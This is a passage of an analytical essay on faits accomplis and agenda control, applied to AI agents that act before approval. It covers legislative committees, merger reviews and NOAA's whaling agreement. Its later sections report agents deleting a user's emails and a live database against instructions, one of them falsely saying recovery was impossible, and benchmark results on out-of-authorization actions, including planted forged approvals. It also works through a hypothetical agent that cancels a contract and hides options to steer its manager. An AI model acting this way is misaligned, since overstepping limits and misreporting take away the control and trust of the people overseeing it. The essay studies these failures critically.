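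The House of Representatives makes its own rules, yet since the late nineteenth century it has often barred members from amending committee bills. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue that a majority would agree to this because a committee has more reason to study a subject if its findings will influence the result.

In their model, a legislature chooses a policy *p* and the outcome is *p* + *ω*, where *ω* is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows at first. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, while the committee wants a somewhat higher one, *x*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants. The committee can do research to learn *ω*, but this adds to its loss. Legislators see whether it did the research, but not what it found.

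Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate this with farm subsidies. Here *ω* is the change in farmers' income from sources other than the government. An agriculture committee that wants farmers to earn more has a reason to understate *ω* so that the legislature will vote for larger subsidies. The legislators know this and discount what they hear. Under an *open rule*, they can amend the bill freely. They then set the subsidy on a rough guess, and the committee may decide that research is not worth the trouble. Under a *closed rule*, they must take the committee's bill or keep the status quo. The committee then gains more from doing the research, and the legislature gets a better-informed policy that leans somewhat towards what the committee wants.

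Suppose the committee's ideal outcome is 0.1 and the status quo is the policy that an uninformed legislature would choose anyway. The formulas then give these results:

| | Legislature's expected loss if the committee does the research | Most the committee would pay for the research |
|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Closed rule | 0.015 | 0.088 |

Without the research, the legislature's expected loss is 0.083 under either rule. If the research costs 0.07, the committee does it only under the closed rule. Legislators who insist on their right to amend would then lose 0.083 instead of 0.015.

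The argument fails when the committee and the legislature want very different things. In this version of the model, once the committee's ideal is more than about 0.2 from the legislature's, an open rule is at least as good for the legislature however much the research costs. Gilligan and Krehbiel add that the legislature can also encourage research by making it cheaper or by appointing committee members whose views are closer to its own.

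With an AI agent, those alternatives may be easier than giving up the right to amend. How thoroughly an agent researches suppliers depends largely on its instructions, training and available computing time. A manager can ask for more research and still change the proposal afterwards. The case for a closed rule would be stronger if agents did less research when they expected a manager to overrule them.

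*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior can have formal authority without real authority. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate look into several projects that seem identical at first, at least one of which would be very bad for the superior. A superior who knows which project is best for the firm picks it. One who has learned nothing accepts the subordinate's recommendation, for fear of picking something worse.

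Let *B* be the value to the superior of their favourite project, and let *αB* be the average value to them of the subordinate's favourite. The number *α* is higher the more their interests agree, up to a maximum of 1. If *E* is the probability that the superior learns what the projects are worth and *e* the probability that the subordinate does, the superior can expect the following, before subtracting the cost of their own investigation:

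E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose *B* = 100 and *α* = 0.7. A superior who investigates little has a 0.2 chance of learning the values, and a hard-working subordinate has a 0.8 chance, so the superior can expect 20 + 44.8 = 64.8. If the superior investigates more and raises their own chance to 0.5, they will overrule the subordinate more often, and the subordinate will have less to gain from finding a good project. If the subordinate's chance then falls to 0.3, the superior can expect only 50 + 10.5 = 60.5, before counting the extra time spent investigating. These figures are invented, and a small enough drop in the subordinate's effort would reverse the result.

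Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to subordinates, including a superior with too much to oversee and decisions that cannot wait. Overloaded superiors approve many projects that are not the best for them. This applies to people who review AI agents. Approving may be the sensible choice for a reviewer who knows much less than the agent and expects it to be mostly right, so a high approval rate, like the one for Claude Code's permission prompts, does not by itself show that reviewers are careless.

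In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can choose any project but may not know which is good, whereas the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's setter model know what the proposal is worth to them but cannot choose another. A manager who can choose among all five booking options still depends on the agent if they cannot tell the suppliers apart.

When a superior keeps formal authority to decide, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's may also communicate less, because the superior could use the information to overrule the subordinate's recommendation. When their interests are close, formal authority can encourage communication instead.

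### One manager and one AI agent

The setter model applies most strongly when the setter and the reviewer want different things. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts for the 1975–76 school year and found that large districts behaved more like bodies that wanted the biggest possible budget, while small ones proposed something closer to what the middle voter wanted. If an AI agent ranked the booking options as the manager does, it would propose the trial whatever the fallback was.

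Oregon's boards also had a legal monopoly on proposals. An agent seldom does, since the manager can ask a colleague, search for suppliers personally or give the task to another agent. These alternatives take time, which gives the first agent its advantage. A second agent with the same speed score would probably make much the same proposal, so it helps only if it judges suppliers differently.

If a setter knew exactly what its reviewers would accept, it would never have a proposal rejected. But in Oregon, 42 of the 111 boards lost their first vote, and Claude Code's users often reject its plans. An agent that is unsure what the manager will accept has to offer something better or risk a refusal. An agent that has read years of the manager's messages and past decisions may be able to judge this more accurately.

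A manager can also send a proposal back and ask for another, as Oregon voters could, since boards could hold several votes in a year. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a series of votes, and it implied that a setter should start high and lower the proposal after each defeat. Ladha and colleagues found that the Oregon boards mostly did not do this. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more and only 10 cut it by more than 2%. Even so, 25 budgets passed on the second vote, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth. The researchers suggest that more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds as school closures came nearer.

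Voters could not use the ballot to say what they would accept, but a manager can say "no long contract" or "show me the options you rejected". If the manager does not know about the trial, whether they ask again depends on what they expect to find. Suppose they see a 50% chance that another search would find an option worth 85, and supplier A will still be available at 60 if it does not. Asking again is then worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points, minus the loss from the delay. A manager who sees no reason to think a better option exists will accept A.

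The voters in the model treat each vote separately, but a manager who reviews proposals every week might also refuse a tolerable one to discourage others like it. Refusing supplier A and keeping the old system would lose the manager 10 points. If the agent then started proposing the best option, the manager would gain 25 points on each later decision of this kind. Aghion and Tirole also note that a superior who deals with a subordinate repeatedly can build a reputation for intervening only when it matters. But past refusals can influence an AI agent only if they reach it through its instructions, a stored memory or further training.

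The assumption that the setter cannot change the fallback fits AI agents least well. Oregon's boards had to work with a figure that went back to 1916. An agent with access to the firm's accounts could lower the fallback from 50 to 10 by canceling the old booking system before asking the manager anything.

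## Acting first and leaving others to accept it

If an agent cancels the old booking system before asking the manager, it presents the manager with a *fait accompli*, French for "accomplished fact". The term covers any change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. Political scientists have studied it mainly in disputes over territory. Courts and regulators also deal with it when an agency or a company goes ahead before a review has finished.

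### Threats and faits accomplis

Suppose the agent threatens to cancel the old contract unless the manager approves supplier C. The agent is still seeking the manager's consent, and the manager can refuse before anything has changed. If the agent cancels the contract first, it doesn't need an answer, because the old system will end unless the manager intervenes.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing the other side into handing it over. A US Army War College podcast gives an example of coercion in which a state builds up forces on a border until its neighbour gives up territory. A fait accompli resembles brute force in that one side takes something without asking, but it still depends on the other side deciding not to fight back.

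Schelling also explained that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges the situation so that the other has the last clear chance to avoid it. For example, if someone parks a car across a narrow gateway and walks away, the next driver has to stop or crash.

A fait accompli can be achieved in a single step and without soldiers. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that scholars often cite Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor coercive. It also reports the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that states had more success acquiring territory by military fait accompli than by coercion.

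Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, uses his own data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's announcement of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), countries that attempted conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war, and this has become the main form of conquest.

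By one count, roughly two-thirds of states that lose territory to a fait accompli immediately try to take it back, and most of those attempts succeed. That success rate probably overstates how easy reversal is, since states are more likely to try when they expect to win. The tactic also risks war. Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis in which the state that acted first misjudged the response.

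States have no overseer, but a manager can shut an AI agent down. The comparison is therefore useful mostly for what it suggests about how hard a change is to undo, even for a manager with full authority over the agent.

### When a fait accompli succeeds

The change has to be complete, or nearly so, before anyone can stop it. After that, the result depends on whether the overseer would rather live with the change than pay to undo it. Let *b* be the value to the overseer of the earlier situation, *c* the value of the changed one and *r* the cost of reversal. The overseer does better by accepting if:

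c > b − r

Suppose an agent reorganises the firm's customer files without asking. The old layout was worth 50 to the manager, the new one is worth 40, and restoring the old one would take staff time worth 15. If the agent had asked, the manager would have refused. Restoring the old layout would now leave the manager with 35, which is less than 40, so they keep the new one. An agent that knows the cost of undoing its action, *r*, can leave the overseer worse off by almost that much and still expect them to accept the result.

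A fait accompli is also more attractive when the penalty is small, late or uncertain. Suppose the agent or company gains *G* if the change stands, which has probability *a*, and faces a penalty *P* with probability *k*. Ignoring any losses from a failed attempt, it benefits on average from acting first if *aG* is greater than *kP*. Even a large penalty may therefore deter very little if it is unlikely.

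In slides for NSI (2018), a US research company, Altman advises states to concentrate on deterring and reversing faits accomplis rather than defending against them. He warns that a clear declared policy is not a complete solution. He often prefers tripwires, small forces placed where an attack on them would bring in a stronger power, as in West Berlin during the Cold War. But he adds that deploying one can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

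### A promise to support whaling

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental consequences of a project before they commit to it, though it doesn't tell them what to decide. An agency can start with an environmental assessment. If this shows the effects would be significant, the agency must prepare a fuller impact statement.

*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington state with a treaty right to hunt whales. The tribe had stopped hunting them in the 1920s, after commercial whaling nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the gray whale was taken off the endangered list in 1994, the Makah asked the government to help them get a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

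In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose a quota once the tribe had documented its need. NOAA had not yet begun an environmental assessment, and it circulated a draft only in August 1997, after opponents of the hunt complained. On 13 October it signed a second agreement with the tribe. Four days later it issued the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact. The whaling commission's annual meeting opened the next day.

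Two of the three judges ruled that the assessment had come too late because the 1996 agreement was already an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". If NOAA had later found significant effects, it would have had to prepare an impact statement and might have broken its contract with the tribe. NOAA could have avoided this by making its promise conditional on the assessment. The two judges also thought the promise had probably slanted the assessment, in which NOAA warned of a difficult controversy with the tribe if the government seemed to withdraw its support.

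NOAA had already made a promise about the hunt by the time it came to decide. By making it, the agency narrowed its own later choice and the public's chance to influence that choice, though the judges disagreed about how much.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld pointed out in dissent that the agreement didn't allow anyone to harpoon a whale. The whaling commission still had to approve a quota, and NOAA still had to issue regulations, which the second agreement did not oblige it to do. He thought no court could have forced NOAA to keep its promise, and he found it hard to imagine one awarding damages. On this view NOAA could still refuse, though the tribe might reasonably have regarded that as a betrayal. Kleinfeld called the question close. In effect, the judges disagreed about how damaging refusal has to become before a commitment counts as irreversible.

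He also objected to the expense of assessing a hunt that might never become possible. The draft and final assessments, with public comments and the finding, came to 200 pages. He compared the majority's rule to booking a hall and paying the band before a couple is engaged.

The court was still able to set aside the finding, suspend the agreement and order a new assessment. The majority doubted that officials who had already promised their support could look at the matter afresh, and considered ordering a full impact statement. Instead, they left it to the agencies to ensure that the new assessment was objective, and told the government that it would have to prove this if the case came back.

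The court could not undo the hunt of May 1999, when Makah whalers took a gray whale. A photograph in E&E News' *NOAA allows Washington state tribe to resume whale hunts* records the event. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit found that substantial questions remained despite the new assessment, and it required an impact statement after all.

The final statement appeared in November 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries, the branch of the agency responsible for whales. In June 2024 it granted the tribe a waiver from a separate law that protects marine mammals. The waiver allows the tribe to hunt up to 25 whales over ten years. *Makah Tribe prepares for whale hunt as permit decision remains pending* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026) reported that the Makah were still waiting for a hunting permit in April 2026. Some of this delay had other causes, including the marine mammal law. But the tribe bore much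 of the burden, even though it had not chosen when NOAA would do its assessment.

### Building before approval

The majority in *Metcalf* relied on *Thomas v. Peterson*, an earlier case in which the US Forest Service wanted to build a road for timber sales and assess the environmental effects of the sales afterwards. The court ruled that the agency must prepare an impact statement before deciding on the road. Once the road was built, officials would be more likely to approve the sales, even if they would have rejected both the road and the sales when considering them together.

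Some invented figures show why. Suppose the timber is worth 80, logging would do damage worth 50, and the road costs 40. The whole project is worth 80 − 50 − 40 = −10, so a reviewer should refuse it. Once the Forest Service has built the road, the 40 can't be recovered. The sales alone are worth 80 − 50 = 30, so the reviewer should approve them, even though the public ends up 10 worse off than if the road had never been built.

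In that case the court acted while the road was still a proposal, so it could keep all the options open. If the road had already been built, the court could still have stopped the sales, but the option of having neither road nor sales would have been lost.

Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks, bridges and highways between the 1920s and the 1960s, used the same reasoning on the politicians who controlled his funds. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Moses would ask for much less than a project would cost, start building, and come back for the rest. Caro reports that Moses liked to say nobody would make him pull up a stake once he had sunk it. After building had started, legislators could no longer choose a smaller project or none at all. They could still refuse the money, but they would have had to explain an unfinished project to voters, and they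 tended to pay.

Moses was weaker when he had to get permission first. In 1939 the federal War Department blocked his proposed bridge between Brooklyn and lower Manhattan before construction began, and the city got a tunnel instead.

### A merger that closed during its review

Illumina, an American company that makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in September 2020 that it would buy GRAIL, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. The European Union's standstill rule forbids companies to complete a merger until the European Commission has finished reviewing it. Illumina completed the purchase on 18 August 2021, while the review was still under way. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, described this as the first time that merging companies had intentionally closed a deal during such a review.

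Illumina said in a statement that day that the deal would expire before the Commission could decide, so buying GRAIL immediately was the only way to allow a full review. It promised to run GRAIL separately during the review. It also argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction because GRAIL did no business in the EU.

*European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) quotes the Commission's conclusion that Illumina had strategically weighed the risk of a fine against the high fee it would owe if the takeover failed. The Commission added that Illumina had considered the profits it might make from closing early, even if it later had to give GRAIL up.

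JD Supra reports a break-up fee of $300 million, and Proffitt reports an eventual fine of about $479 million. Suppose Illumina had known both figures and had been certain to owe the fee if it waited. Ignoring other gains and losses, closing early would have been cheaper on average if the chance of a fine was below 300/479, or about 63%.

The Commission could no longer simply refuse and leave the two companies as they were. In the European Commission's *Mergers* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, who was responsible for competition policy, complained that the early closing had put the effectiveness of advance review at risk. What the Commission did next appears in the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024):

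| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Orders Illumina to keep GRAIL separate and viable, restricts the exchange of confidential information, and tells GRAIL to prepare for a possible sale |
| September 2022 | Prohibits the merger, because Illumina could cut GRAIL's rivals off from its sequencing systems |
| July 2023 | Fines Illumina about €432 million and GRAIL €1,000 |
| October 2023 | Orders Illumina to dispose of GRAIL |
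| April 2024 | Approves Illumina's plan for doing so |

Illumina completed the separation in June 2024 and kept 14.5% of GRAIL. By then, 21 months had passed since the prohibition, and Illumina had owned GRAIL for 34 months. Its promise to keep the companies apart made the separation easier, and the Commission treated the promise as a mitigating circumstance when it set the fine. But the spin-off did not return GRAIL to the other shareholders Illumina had bought out, who had received about $3.1 billion in cash as well as Illumina shares.

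In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction to review the deal, as Illumina had argued. The Commission had taken the case at the request of France and five other countries, none of which could review the deal under its own law. *Illumina-Grail merger* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that the Commission may not accept such requests, because companies must be able to tell easily whether their deal needs approval and from whom. Three days later the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the prohibition and the fine. Illumina (2024) announced that it no longer had to pay the fine.

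Pharmaphorum's *Illumina avoids hefty EU fine over Grail merger* notes that the ruling came too late to prevent Illumina's separation from GRAIL, which Illumina had chosen partly because of opposition from the US Federal Trade Commission. The European Commission had thus also created a situation that others had to accept, by enforcing its decision before the courts had settled whether it had the right to make one.

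Waiting might not have served Illumina any better, because by its own account the deal would have expired before a court victory three years later. The case is therefore better evidence that a dispute over who has the right to decide can outlast the options at stake than it is an example of a company simply evading its overseer. It is also evidence that keeping the two companies separate preserved more of those options than fully merging them would have.

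### Cancelling the old booking contract

In the booking example, the agent's speed score favours supplier C. Suppose the agent cancels the old contract before it presents any proposal. The fallback drops from 50 to 10, because the firm will soon have no working system. The trial of supplier B, worth 85, also becomes impossible, because the old system would have to run alongside it. Suppliers A, B and C are still available, with values of 60, 80 and 30.

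How much the manager loses depends heavily on which other options they know about. The table compares a manager who sees every option still open with one who sees only supplier C and the fallback. Losses are relative to the trial.

| | Manager sees every open option | Manager sees only supplier C |
|---|---|---|
| **Old contract kept** | Picks the trial at 85, loss 0 | Refuses C and keeps the old system at 50, loss 35 |
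| **Old contract cancelled** | Picks supplier B at 80, loss 5 | Accepts C at 30, loss 55 |

A well-informed manager loses only 5 points if the agent cancels the contract. If the agent hides the alternatives but the old system is still there, the manager loses 35. If the agent does both, the manager loses 55, which is 15 more than the separate losses combined. A manager who knows about supplier B can avoid a bad fallback, and one with a decent fallback can reject a bad proposal. A manager with neither approves C, which gives the agent its highest score.

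The old supplier might agree to reinstate the contract for a fee. If both managers count the fee as 10 points, the one who sees only supplier C will pay it, since 50 − 10 = 40 is better than 30. The well-informed manager won't, because the trial would now be worth 75 and supplier B is worth 80. On the firm's records, one manager would have reversed the cancellation and the other would have let it stand, although neither had wanted the contract cancelled, so an overseer's acceptance afterwards is weak evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

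All this assumes the manager knows about the cancellation. A manager who doesn't will refuse supplier C, expecting to keep a system worth 50, and may find out only when that system stops working. The manager is then left with the fallback, worth 10, a loss of 75, until the firm can arrange something else.

### When early action is welcome

People often delegate because they want someone to act without asking. If an agent collects quotes from all the suppliers and drafts a comparison while a manager is in a meeting, the manager has lost nothing, and might have been annoyed if the agent had stopped to ask whether to begin.

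The overseer has delegated some choices to the agent. If the manager says "book any hotel under $150 a night", the agent rules out the other hotels when it books one, but it is using discretion that it was meant to use. Preparation is also usually harmless, even on a matter that the overseer will decide. The *Metcalf* majority objected to the binding promise, but said that agencies may develop a proposal, and even name the course they prefer, before an assessment is complete.

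In an emergency, waiting also removes options, so urgency can justify the smallest step that prevents the harm and leaves the rest of the decision open. Suppose an agent discovers at three in the morning that the booking system is leaking customers' card numbers, and it can't reach anyone. Nobody can recall stolen numbers, so the agent should probably take the payment page offline and report what it has done. The manager can put the page back in a minute. The leak doesn't justify cancelling the supplier's contract, which can wait until morning.

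Claims of urgency need some scrutiny, since the party that wants to act may have helped set the deadline. Illumina's deadline came from its own purchase agreement. The company replied that the deadline had seemed reasonable when the parties agreed on it, because it had relied on the Commission's public statements that mergers of this type would not yet be reviewed. An agent has a weaker excuse if it starts a negotiation on Thursday and accepts an offer that expires on Friday.

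The last category is decisions that the overseer has reserved. For example, the manager may ask the agent to propose a replacement and say that they will decide. If the agent instead cancels the old system and moves the firm to supplier B, the manager ends up with a value of 80 and may be pleased. But the agent could not be sure of the values in advance, and the manager might have known that supplier B was in financial trouble.

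Kleinfeld argued in dissent that officials nearly always have a preferred policy by the time they assess it, and that if courts treat every written sign of a preference as proof of bias, officials will stop writing their preferences down. An agent could likewise stop saying which supplier it favours if its overseer penalises it for doing so. An overseer loses little when an agent states a preference or asks a supplier to hold an offer without obligation, because they can still refuse on the same terms as before, but they lose that option once the agent has cancelled the contract.

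## What AI agents have done before getting approval

The agent that cancels a booking contract before asking is a hypothetical example, but real agents have deleted emails and a company database after their users told them to wait. Researchers have since used controlled tests to measure how often agents go beyond their instructions. Their counts include oversteps that leave the user's options open.

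### Two deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's accounts. She told it to look through an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and to do nothing until she said so. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had managed a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks. But it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to her post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

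Accounts differ on whether the agent permanently deleted Summer Yue's emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as irreversibly deleted, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page refers only to an attempt to delete them. If the messages went to a bin, restoring them would have taken her some time. If the agent deleted them permanently, she could no longer make the decision she had reserved for herself.

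In the other case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on code and actions.

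Lemkin got the data back. The agent had told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand even though a usable copy still existed.

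Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Both stories come mainly from the users' own posts, and neither gives any idea of how common such behaviour is.

### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of *out-of-authorization action*, meaning an act outside what the user's instruction allowed, whether or not it did harm. To measure this behavior, they built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on those cases. The first 44 tasks recreate the original cases, and the other 242 vary the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent.

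Each task has an instruction, a description of what counts as finishing, and a list of acts the instruction did not permit. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but along the way it exceeds its authorization by posting a reply that contains the user's sensitive code.

The agents worked with simulated applications and made-up data. Nothing technical prevented them from doing the forbidden act, and a permitted way to finish the task was always available. A language model played the user. It answered the agent's questions and refused any forbidden act the agent proposed, but it never volunteered a warning.

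Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results to it. They ran every task once in each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. In OpenAI's framework at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any combination, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%. Another language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97.

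| Share of runs (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepped, all runs | 15.4 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 23.7 |
| Overstepped, low effort | 17.0 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 24.1 |
| Overstepped, high effort | 13.9 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| Overstepped, benign pressure | 18.4 | 25.1 | 21.6 | 28.7 |
| Overstepped, malicious injection | 11.7 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
| Asked the user before finishing | 43.2 | 45.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 |

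Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped somewhat less when it reasoned more, but Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped somewhat more. Users therefore can't count on a higher reasoning setting to make an agent respect limits better.

Agents completed 92% of their tasks, but they overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed. A reviewer who checks only whether the task was completed would miss all of these cases.

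The pressure rows in the table come from 87 matched pairs of tasks. One version of each pair contained a malicious instruction or a forged approval, planted where the agent would find it. The other applied ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction from the user, a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut, or a suggestion from someone with no authority that the forbidden act would be fine. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% in the malicious versions, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Much of this behaviour would therefore continue even with defences against attackers.

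Higher stakes did not clearly make the agents more careful. In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the act would directly cause harm, such as lost data or money, and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every combination. In 24.3% of these groups of three runs, the agent overstepped at least once. Good behaviour on one run is therefore limited evidence about the next, as Yue found when she moved from the test inbox to her own.

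Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. They derived every task from a case in which an agent had overstepped, and they kept or added a source of temptation. Most people have plenty of work tasks with neither feature. But the test tasks were short, limited to five minutes and 35 turns. An agent that works for hours has more chances to overstep, so the rate for long tasks could well be higher.

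### Whether asking helps

Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

Asking may not itself prevent overstepping. The agents decided for themselves whether to ask, and whatever led an agent to ask may also have led it to behave well. For instance, some tasks have more obvious limits than others, and an obvious limit could prompt both a question and restraint.

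The invented figures below show how large a gap this could produce. In this example, agents overstep in 10% of runs when the limit is obvious and 30% when it is easy to miss, whether or not they ask.

| | Runs with a question | Oversteps | Runs without a question | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit is obvious | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Limit is easy to miss | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 8 (13%) | 140 | 32 (23%) |

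The totals are close to the real results. This doesn't mean that asking is useless, only that the comparison can't settle the matter.

Timing also complicates the comparison between runs with and without questions. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the runs with an overstep, but in 214 of these (68%) it asked only after it had first overstepped, too late to prevent that act. Counting such runs as consultations makes asking look less useful than it may be. However, an agent that oversteps in its second step has had little chance to ask first, which makes the runs without questions look worse.

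The simulated user was always available and had instructions to refuse every forbidden proposal, but real people may be away, or may agree because the agent frames the request well. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers need to study real users before treating the association as a causal benefit. A direct test would require agents to ask in a random half of the runs.

When an agent reported a forbidden act after the fact, the simulated user was supposed to tell it to stop and finish. The user's instructions also barred it from giving the agent new tasks, so it could not tell the agent to undo the act. The benchmark can therefore measure how often agents create a fait accompli, but not how often a user would manage to undo one.

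### When the instructions state their limits

People rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what programming agents do when those limits are unstated. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, uses ordinary requests with no malicious content. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The researchers tried four agent products, and three deleted the passwords.

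Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios in which the request included a paragraph setting out what the agent had permission to do, then removed that paragraph and changed nothing else. When Claude Code was running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the share of runs in which it overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

If a benchmark spells out the limits in every prompt, agents can follow them without working out what the user would want, so they will look safer in the test than they are with a user who writes "clean this up".

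The usual effect of a written limit is probably much smaller than 17 points. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and one of the rates fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when they generated the scenarios from a different random starting point. In their main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was 2.6 points.

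Across that main set, the framework seemed to matter more than the model. OpenHands, which by default stops and asks whether to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The rates for the other three frameworks, including Claude Code, ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Even though it stops to ask, OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the others did.

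Later results make this harder to interpret. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four frameworks with five models, and OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest rate, at 57.2%. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands was only slightly better than the other frameworks, at 18.1% against 19.6% and 19.7%. The studies used different tasks, models and versions, and a framework's settings may matter more than which framework is used. The first result alone is not a good reason to choose OpenHands.

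Agents overstepped in 19.5% of SNARE's 10,000 runs, almost the same rate as in AuthorizationBench. The match is a coincidence, because SNARE is designed to find scenarios that make agents overstep and to run those more often. It keeps a running estimate of the overstepping rate for each type of scenario, draws a random value around each estimate, and runs the types with the highest draws. It also adds text or files that put more pressure on the agent.

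Suppose agents overstep in 10% of runs on one type of scenario and 40% on another. With 50 runs of each, a researcher would expect 25 oversteps. If the sampler does 20 runs of the first and 80 of the second, the expected number is 34, although the agents behave no differently. SNARE limits this effect by using at least 15 of each agent's 500 runs to test each of its 24 kinds of overstepping, but the overall rate still depends on how much the sampler favors scenarios where agents overstep more often.

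Findings also depend on what counts as overstepping. Under SNARE's rules, an agent oversteps if it creates a file that nobody asked for, though the user can usually fix this by just deleting the file.

### What users report

Two groups of researchers have classified agent failures in real-world use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or AI models. They used a language model to identify 6,623 cases in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect.

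In 276 of these cases (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking for confirmation when it should have. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have carried on. Actions taken before approval also appear in other categories, such as doing work outside the task (7.5%) and disregarding an explicit instruction (13.0%). The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

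Reports of missing confirmation thus outnumber reports of needless asking by more than three to one. This ratio is inflated because people post about what upsets them, and needless questions are only a mild annoyance. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, needless asking was among the failures they rated least serious, with an average of 1.9 out of 5. Acting without confirmation was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. People don't post about failures they haven't noticed, which reduces the ratio.

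The survey gave another reason to doubt that the Reddit shares show how common each kind of failure is. Participants read short descriptions of failures and said which they had experienced. How often they had experienced each kind was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. However, only 14 to 17 people judged each kind, so the survey's own estimates are rough.

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases. In the largest category, with 261 incidents, an agent did or accessed more than the user thought they had delegated. In most of these, a person was directing the system at every turn. For example, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and got one with lighter skin.

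The agent took the lead in 242 incidents, which are closer to the cases of Yue and Lemkin. It exceeded its boundaries in 91 of them. In 54, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 17, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed. An incident could fall into more than one of these groups. Wang and colleagues have no category for agents that ask when they don't need to, but such cases would rarely appear in a database of harms and controversies.

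### Which acts removed an option

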